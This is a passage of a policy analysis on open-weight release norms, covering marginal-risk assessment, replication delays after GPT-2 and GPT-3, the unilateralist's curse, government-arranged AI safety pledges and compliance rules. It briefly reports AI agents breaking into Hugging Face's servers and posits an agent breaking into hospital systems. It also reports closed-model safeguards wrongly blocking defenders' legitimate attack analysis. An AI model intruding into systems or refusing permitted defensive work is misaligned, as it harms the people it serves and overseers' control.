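Part of the dispute was about facts. The critics of GPT-4chan had no agreed way to judge how much harm it added, and Kapoor and colleagues proposed one in 2024. They defined marginal risk as the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as a web search. Their framework has six steps:

- Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
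- Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
- Describe the existing defences.
- Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
- Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
- State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each type of harm, and found that six were incomplete. One study of disinformation, for example, showed that language models made propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of distributing it, which probably matters more. They added that an incomplete study might still be right about the danger.

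Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both found the same flaw in a sample of code. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Editing software had long made such images possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them, and some of these models run on a phone. It was too late to stop those models from spreading, so Kapoor and colleagues favoured action against the people and platforms that distributed the images or models built to make them.

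The 25 authors included Liang, Biderman, and employees of Meta and Hugging Face, so advocates of openness were well represented. Even so, the framework did not automatically support their position, as the result on sexual images shows. It also made the disagreement more precise, because critics could now identify the step they disputed.

Kapoor and colleagues warned that their risk assessment framework was not enough to determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

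The choice of baseline causes a further problem. If a rule allowed any release that added less than 5% to the existing risk, ten releases in a row that each added 4% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by 48%. A rule could avoid this by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, but a developer that chose its own would naturally pick the one that made its model look safest.

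### Open weights in 2026

The 2024 judgement about software vulnerabilities assumed that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic now disputes this for at least one model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says Anthropic published a report in September 2026 arguing that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* complains that leaders of such companies routinely call their open competitors risky. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its evidence independently, but it does not make the evidence wrong.

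The supporters of openness have changed more than their arguments have. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter against premature restrictions on open weights (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI signed later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). Google also signed, but Anthropic did not.

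NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that Meta earns its money from advertising. EleutherAI's volunteers were suspicious of large companies that called restriction a safety measure. Anyone with the same suspicions today would also have to apply them to large companies that praise openness.

Concern about the concentration of power persists. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute was the lead author of a study on the risks of open release, one of those that Kapoor and colleagues had found incomplete. *Media Monitor* quotes her view that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

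Hugging Face also had a practical reason to value open weights in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its servers. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. EleutherAI had worried that a company's safeguards would shut out people with a legitimate need, as happened here. Shevlane's answer would be to give known defenders a higher level of access. That could work, but the developer would have to approve them before an attack, because victims may have only hours to respond.

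The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a way to combine openness with testing. American companies would get antitrust protection for cooperating on security only if they published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies that went without the protection would have no duty to publish or test, and foreign developers such as Z.ai would have little reason to take part.

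## Did quick replication make restraint pointless?

A developer that withholds a model achieves little if someone else soon publishes one like it. By November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work for GPT-2, because motivated people could rebuild it. If other models were as easy to copy, a binding rule on release would have taken developers' time and money without keeping similar models from being published.

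### How long outsiders took

Outsiders needed anywhere from four months to more than two years to publish a counterpart to the best-known restricted models of the period.

| Original | Counterpart | Parameters | Delay | Training cost | Form of release | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion), February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6 months | About $50,000 | Open weights | Similar to GPT-2 on most datasets |
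| GPT-3 (175 billion), May 2020 | GPT-Neo, March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | 10 months | – | Open weights | 62% on LAMBADA (larger model) |
| GPT-3 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 6 billion | 13 months | – | Open weights | 70% on LAMBADA |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022 | 20 billion | 21 months | – | Open weights | 72% on LAMBADA |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 175 billion | 23 months | About $1.7 million for the final run | Gated | About 2% worse than GPT-3 across 14 benchmarks |
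| GPT-3 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 26 months | $2–5 million, with experiments | Open weights, some uses forbidden | Not clearly better than GPT-3 |
| DALL-E 2 (3.5 billion), April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | About 1 billion | 4 months | About $600,000 | Open weights, some uses forbidden | Different design, so not a like-for-like copy |

The delays run from the month the original developer announced its model. The costs of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion are their developers' estimates. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76% right.

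OpenGPT-2 was the cheapest of these. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students at Brown University had built it with no previous experience with language models. The students adapted the published code of Grover, kept most of its settings, and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had done. They compared their model with OpenAI's by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, and got similar results on most datasets. They reasoned that many other people could do the same, so withholding their copy would protect nobody.

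Models of the same size do not always perform equally well, however. Earlier that year Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a co-founder of EleutherAI, had trained a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. *Addendum* reports a perplexity (lower is better) of 43.8 on a standard set of Wikipedia text, against 18.7 for GPT-2, and 109.5 against 8.6 on LAMBADA. Leahy blamed differences in his training setup, and thought his model was less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He believed he could easily fix the faults, but decided not to fix them or release the model.

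EleutherAI's models were much smaller than GPT-3 and did not match it. The first open model of GPT-3's size and roughly its quality was therefore OPT-175B, and only approved researchers could get it.

Stable Diffusion was released four months after DALL-E 2, but that gap does not show how long replication took. Researchers in Germany and their colleagues had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Several groups were close to building good image generators at the same time, so OpenAI could not have kept the ability to itself by restricting its own model.

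### One release is enough

Suppose ten developers can build a model, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it. The chance that none does is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. With three developers, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. The chance of publication grows with the number of developers, even if none becomes less careful.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that someone in a group may take a harmful action even when everyone means well. In their model, each of *N* people can take an action that affects everybody, and wants to take it only if it does more good than harm. Each person sees the action's true value, *V*, plus an independent random error, and acts if the sum is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors,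 the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

If the action's true value, *V*, is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the action is taken. Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the goods' value.

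A developer that understands the problem can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence of benefit when more developers could publish. In one version of the model, where true values and errors are equally spread around zero, when two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. Developers could also pool their information or agree to accept a majority vote.

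American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. A vote among AI developers would have a further problem, which Bostrom and colleagues noticed, because it would leave out the people a release might harm and anyone who thought the model a bad idea and so decided not to build it.

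Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly support more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, stresses this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. That is possible but hard to check, and EleutherAI's supporters could fairly cite the research its models made possible as a success of acting alone.

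The assumption of independent decisions fits AI developers badly, because in the summer of 2019 they copied one another's caution. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that none had yet released a full-size model. Hugging Face held back a large model, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. According to Shevlane, AI21 did not think GPT-2 was risky enough to justify OpenAI's schedule but followed it out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues". Leahy had intended to publish but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers. If ten developers all follow a leader who has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of a release is 10%, rather than the 65% it would be if each independently had a 10% chance of publishing.

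That restraint lasted only until somebody disagreed. The Brown students published OpenGPT-2 later the same month.

Restriction can also provoke a release, as it did with the open counterparts to GPT-3. People who object to a restriction are the most likely to go to the trouble of building a copy, so those able to publish one are often those who most want to. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% chance of publishing and a tenth, which objects to secrecy, has a 91% chance. The average is 10%, but the chance that at least one of them publishes is 92%. Persuading the other nine never to publish would only lower that to 91%.

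The tenth developer might also have judged the harm correctly but published anyway for commercial reasons, like the challenger in the earlier example. In that case, better estimates of the harm would not have stopped it.

### What held the replicators up

In late 2022, Ben Cottier finished *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of how models like GPT-3 spread, for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine language models, drawing on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. He counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture as the original and benchmark scores within 2% of the original's. He admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and OPT-175B only just met it.

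Other large companies had caught up with GPT-3 long before OPT-175B. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but it did not publish a paper about it for another year and kept the weights private. Cottier identified nine models comparable to GPT-3 that came before OPT-175B, and none had widely available weights. This could have happened without coordination, since if each model had an independent 10% chance of being released, there would be a 39% chance that none were. Rich companies could therefore replicate GPT-3 fairly quickly, but the public still waited almost two years for the weights of a comparable model.

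Computing power was the main obstacle to replication, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), and that the figure for Meta's OPT-175B two years later was $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, he estimated totals of about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Meta had newer processors that could be up to six times more efficient, and developers had published more tools and advice by then. Withholding a model protects it less each year because copying gets cheaper.

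Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI had slowed others by keeping its training code private. He thought that if OpenAI had published the code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have appeared two months sooner (90% interval one to six months), and OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). A lack of suitable training data, and of code for preparing it, delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks (one to ten).

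These figures are informed guesses. Rethink Priorities warned that much of its data was highly uncertain, many of its conclusions were based on argument and intuition, and all its cases came from one narrow field. The intervals express Cottier's confidence. Nobody can observe what EleutherAI's volunteers would have done with OpenAI's code.

The difference between the two delays is still plausible. Meta had experienced engineers who could write the code themselves, while most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the project part-time. Secrecy therefore slows people with few resources more than it slows large companies and, presumably, governments. Solaiman and colleagues had similarly expected GPT-2's staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

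OpenAI also revealed that GPT-3 worked, and that news was more useful than code. Cottier thought that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model but had not realised how useful it would be. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have discovered this for about six months (range one to 18 months). OpenAI had also published its training settings, which saved anyone copying the model about 8% of the computing cost (range 1% to 20%). Of the three texts of 2021 and 2022, only Partnership on AI's white paper covered what a research paper might reveal.

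Withholding weights is still worthwhile when training is expensive, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. Cottier estimated that someone with BLOOM's weights could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing, after perhaps three months' work by one very good computer science graduate. By 2022, only well-funded companies and their partners had trained models like GPT-3, but once OPT-175B and BLOOM were released, hundreds or thousands of people could run one on their own setup.

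### What the delay of GPT-2 bought

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but a model of that quality was public after six, when OpenGPT-2 appeared in August. A six-month delay is still useful if it postpones serious harm or if people use the time to prepare.

Researchers used the delay in releasing GPT-2 to work on detection. In May, OpenAI published samples from all four sizes of the model, along with a simple detector. For text from the largest model, the detector classified between 74% and 93% of samples correctly, depending on the method used to sample words. OpenAI released a better detector in November, with a detection rate of about 95%. GLTR, a tool made by other researchers, highlights words to which a language model assigns a low probability. It raised untrained readers' success at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%.

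None of this was good enough to filter a large website. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If a site received a million posts and a machine wrote 1% of them, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. The Middlebury team also found that fine-tuning GPT-2 made its text considerably harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI concluded that websites would also have to look at other signs, such as how quickly an account posts.

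Much of the detection research would have been possible without the delay, since researchers used the smaller versions of GPT-2 or trained their own models. Grover's developers argued that publishing large models helps people defend against them. A staged release can delay public access and still support defensive research if researchers get the full model early. OpenAI gave four partners this access, though each partnership took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues suggested approving researchers once and then letting them study several models on the same terms. OpenAI also published a template of its legal agreement for other developers to use.

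OpenAI also watched public forums where people might plan to use GPT-2 for spam or propaganda. It found some discussion but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The discussion seemed to follow the press coverage of February and had declined by mid-May. OpenAI decided that the threat from less skilled users was less immediate than it had feared, although it could not see what governments or organised criminals were doing. These findings suggest that the delay prevented little harm, at least of the kinds OpenAI could observe.

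OpenAI had less success finding out how far replication efforts had got. It often did not know whom to ask at another organisation or how to discuss unreleased work. The better communication channels it called for would have taken very little effort to set up, and OpenAI could have used them to learn how much time its delay would gain.

Delaying GPT-2 therefore helped modestly but did not produce a reliable defence. GPT-3 gave the field much more time. Cottier thought that OpenAI had held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine, and that both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly. Outsiders then needed 23 months to match GPT-3. By the end of that period, the groups working on release norms had produced a white paper with recommendations and were about to propose a review board. Fast replication does not explain why two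 years passed without a binding rule, though it may have discouraged some developers from promising restraint.

### The gap in 2026

Open models now follow the best closed ones closely. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were behind by an average of four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

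The answer depends partly on what counts as catching up. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, not just statistically tie with it, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has widened slightly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on that index, and GLM-5.2 scored 51.

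Epoch gave two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Epoch can also include only models with enough public results, and closed developers do not always release their best models, as OpenAI later showed with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The four-month lag and the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B measure different things, so they do not show that copying has become six times faster. Cottier timed one attempt to rebuild a particular model, while Epoch compares the general ability of models that different companies train for their own reasons. The lag also does not show how long a rule on release would delay anyone, because it depends on the decisions of the few companies, many of them Chinese, that train very capable models and choose to publish the weights. If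 they stopped publishing, the lag would grow even if nobody's technical ability had changed.

The lag can also be longer than average in a dangerous field. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, open models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Software companies could use those months to find and repair flaws with closed models before attackers had an equally capable open model, but they also have to get the repairs to users in time. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

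## Did voluntary pledges arranged by governments work better?

In 2023, governments began arranging the kind of pledges that developers had earlier drafted themselves. Seven American companies made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and sixteen companies from several countries made commitments to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's current term for AI in general.

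No statute required any of these promises, but they went further than the joint statement of June 2022 because the signatories said what they themselves would do. In the earlier statement, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had only advised the industry.

### Who promised what

| | Joint statement, 2022 | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
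| Signatories | Cohere, OpenAI, AI21 Labs | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; nine more by July 2024 | 16 companies, including Mistral, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu; four more later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Main promise | None, only advice | Test new models, protect unreleased weights, publish reports | Set limits on severe risk and withhold any model that would exceed them | Four layers of controls and audits |
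| Who checks | Nobody | Outside testers chosen by the company | Mainly the company | An outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None | None |
| Open-weight release | General hope that the advice would help | No test required specifically for it | No separate rule | No mention in the four layers |

OpenAI is the only company behind all four texts. Microsoft and Amazon made both earlier government-arranged pledges but did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

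The 2023 pledge contained eight commitments. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders "red-team" their models, or try to make them do harmful things, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward people who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4.

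The companies came closer to a release norm in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of severe risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the model's risks below the threshold. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether a model had reached it. It could also revise its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic's new conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, but the Seoul text specified no consequence for breaking it.

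The Accord concerns a company's internal organisation more than its release decisions. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
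- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories left open the choice of auditor and the method of testing. An auditor could therefore find that a company's controls worked as intended even if they were designed to allow a good deal of risk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

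### The advice of 2022, item by item

The 2022 statement covered several matters that later signatories ignored, such as working conditions for people who review a model's outputs. OpenAI and its partners wanted those workers to be able to opt out of a given task.

| Advice in 2022 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid harmful uses and enforce the rules | Publicly report inappropriate uses | Reduce severe risks to below the company's thresholds | Monitor for cyber, biological and chemical threats |
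| Evaluate models thoroughly | Internal and external red-teaming | Assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Monitor models, with outside review of the controls |
| Document weaknesses | Public reports on abilities and limits | Public information, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets | Reports to the board committee |
| Disclose lessons about safety | Share information with companies and governments | Share further details with trusted bodies, including governments | Regular meetings on standards |
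| Build diverse teams and seek broad input | Research on bias and other social risks | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do | None |
| Treat workers in the supply chain with respect | None | None | None |

Over these four years, companies made firmer promises about testing but not about public reporting. Under the 2023 commitments, outsiders could read a company's report on a new model and criticise it. The Accord's auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings.

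These similarities do not show that officials drew on the 2022 statement, which neither the 2023 White House text nor the Seoul text cites. OpenAI and Cohere made both of those pledges, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had praised the 2022 principles, so company staff could have carried ideas from one text to the next. But testing a product and documenting its faults are ordinary precautions that officials could easily have thought of independently. The Accord's layers look more like a listed company's checks on its accounts (internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee) than like anything AI researchers proposed in 2021 or 2022, though that likeness does not prove where the idea came from either.

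In comments published with the 2022 joint statement, Percy Liang of Stanford asked for more voices from universities, industry and civil society, saying that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. That request had not been met by 2026, as all of the Accord's signatories apart from the president are corporate.

### Open weights in the later pledges

The White House's summary of the 2023 pledge came closest to addressing the practice of publishing model weights. According to the summary, the companies considered it vital to release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". This was mainly a promise to guard against theft. A company could still choose to publish its weights after considering the risks, whatever it concluded about them. Meta published Llama 2 three days before making the pledge and continued to publish models afterwards.

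The Seoul promise could have restrained open-weight developers more, since publishing weights is one way to deploy a model. A careful developer would have to set a stricter threshold for publication than for API access, because publication is irreversible. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul and later published GLM-5.3, the model that Epoch found could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Whether the release broke the company's promise depends on what threshold it had set. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, did not list a safety framework from Zhipu in its 2025 surveys of such frameworks.

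Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, signed the Accord. They promised to monitor models during deployment. Like the companies that wrote the 2022 principles, they did not say what should replace monitoring once people have downloaded a model.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023 to score all 16 companies that had made them. They gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

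The study measures what the public could verify, which may differ from what companies actually did. A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have had excellent defences and kept them quiet, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company can also score highly by describing its testing at length and still test poorly. Even so, a lack of public evidence is a real failing in a voluntary scheme, since publicity was the only sanction available. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can check.

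The Seoul pledge is easier to check in one respect, because it required companies to publish a framework by a deadline. In March 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the summit. The deadline probably persuaded some of the other nine to publish, though they also knew that the European Union was preparing rules for the same models.

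*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) then graded those twelve documents on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. They scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

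Those low scores don't show that companies broke their promises. The Seoul signatories had agreed to define thresholds but not to express them as numbers, so a framework could satisfy the pledge and still do badly on this test. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' written plans, not whether the companies followed them.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to prove that a company has broken a voluntary pledge. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitment to be open about its testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The signatories had promised to publish information but had set no deadline for doing so after a model's release, and no official body had the job of deciding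 who was right.

### What a government adds

The parliamentarians could at least quote a promise Google had made to their own government, whereas the joint statement of 2022 gave critics no such promise to quote. A government can also bring competitors together, get their chief executives to commit in public, and set a date that companies would be embarrassed to miss. Partnership on AI could convene the same companies, but it could not offer them a meeting with a president or put as much pressure on them.

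A government can also keep the terms secret. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing the most capable models before release. On 9 September a coalition of advocates was still asking him to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to advanced systems. If the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to them, and only the officials who run the scheme can apply political pressure.

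A White House invitation also does not change competition law. In 1940, oil companies that had jointly propped up prices argued before the Supreme Court that federal officials had known of the plan and encouraged it. The Court ruled against the companies because the officials' approval gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. So if the Accord's signatories agreed at one of their regular meetings to delay their next models, they would run the same legal risk as if they had agreed elsewhere.

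Political backing also ends when governments change. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that made part of the voluntary scheme mandatory by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* recounts that Trump revoked the order as soon as he returned to office in January 2025. The companies' 2023 promises remained, because the companies had said they would keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. But the new administration had little interest in asking about them. Within weeks, Anthropic had removed material about the commitments from its website, and it confirmed that it still stood by them only after the press noticed.

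Part of the voluntary system survived the change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let a federal institute test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed the institute and changed its priorities but kept it, and the testing continued. An office with staff and a useful service seems more likely to survive such a change than a list of promises.

The Accord's political support may not last. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Democratic majorities elected in November are likely to investigate technology companies that grew close to Trump. Democrats might demand proof that the signatories have appointed their auditors, or they might treat the Accord as a favour to the companies and replace it. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws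 or regulations".

### How a promise can acquire indirect force

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) contrasts Trump's description of the Accord as "morally binding" with its lack of any formal enforcement mechanism. A pledge can still have legal effects if officials use it to judge conduct under other laws. For example, a regulator could treat a false public promise as deception. Prosecutors, who already consider how well a company polices itself, could also take a pledge into account.

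On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how its prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". That group is far larger than the Accord's six signatories and includes, for example, any bank that uses an AI agent to handle payments. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, wanted companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

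According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the nine-page memo cites the Accord and encourages companies to have rigorous internal controls that find and fix problems quickly. A company under investigation should be ready to explain what its AI was authorised to do, how it tracked risks and how managers learned of incidents. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that the controls are effective.

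These answers can affect whether prosecutors bring charges and what a company pays if they do. The department's earlier guidance (Department of Justice, 2024) explains that federal sentencing guidelines consider whether a company had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. A company starts with a culpability score of five, and an effective programme can reduce it by three points. The recommended fine is one to two times a base amount at a score of five, and 0.4 to 0.8 times that amount at a score of two. If the base amount were $10 million and nothing else affected the score, the programme would lower the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

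That is a substantial discount, but a company gets it only after a conviction. If a company thought it had a 5% chance of being convicted, the $9 million difference between the midpoints of the two ranges would be worth $450,000 in advance. Serious controls at a large AI developer could easily cost more than that. Persuading prosecutors not to bring charges could be worth much more, especially to a company that depends on government contracts.

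The guidance does not make the Accord compulsory. According to its cover page, which Smalley quotes, the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular testing method or compliance structure. A company with no external auditor would therefore not violate the guidance, though it might find it harder to convince a prosecutor that its controls worked. Even a company with all four layers could face charges if its managers took part in a crime or deliberately ignored one. Smalley also reports that a company is not criminally liable merely because its AI system behaves in an unplanned way.

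The Accord may also have made little difference to what prosecutors ask. The department had already added AI risks to its general compliance guidance in September 2024, according to an official's speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. In October 2026 the attorney general asked the new task force to write compliance guidance, but also to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The memo's citation shows that officials consulted the Accord, but they might have written the same advice without it.

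All of this applies only when someone has broken an existing law. Prosecutors can ask whether a company had working controls if its AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while managers ignore repeated warnings. But they have no crime to investigate if a developer lawfully publishes the weights of a dangerous model without testing it, however poor its compliance programme.

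## What do the later laws require, and do they govern release?

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws on the most powerful foundation models. A developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model without testing it could now be breaking one of these laws, depending on how it trained the model, how much money it makes and what it has promised.

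Such laws can require developers to disclose to the public or a regulator what their models can do. They can require risk management, which includes testing a model and reducing the dangers found. They can also require permission before release, as medicines laws do for new drugs. A developer can meet a disclosure duty by publishing an alarming report and still release the model the same day. The norms of 2020–2022 concerned the decision to release, and a law can meet all four conditions for a binding rule without affecting that decision.

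### Reports to the federal government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, created a reporting duty for companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). They had to tell the federal government about the training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of any red-team tests. A company with bad results had to report them but could still publish the weights. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

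The threshold was far above the computation used to train any model from the period of the voluntary norms. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations, or one three-hundredth of the threshold. Google's PaLM needed about 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

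The order also called for a study of open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published in July 2024. NTIA assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare them with agreed thresholds and be ready to act. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but a government that waits for clear signs of danger may see them only after the weights have been published.

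### The bill that would have banned some releases

California's legislature went further in August 2024 by passing SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would also have had to consider versions that other people might cheaply fine-tune from the model, so the bill directly addressed open weights. It would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

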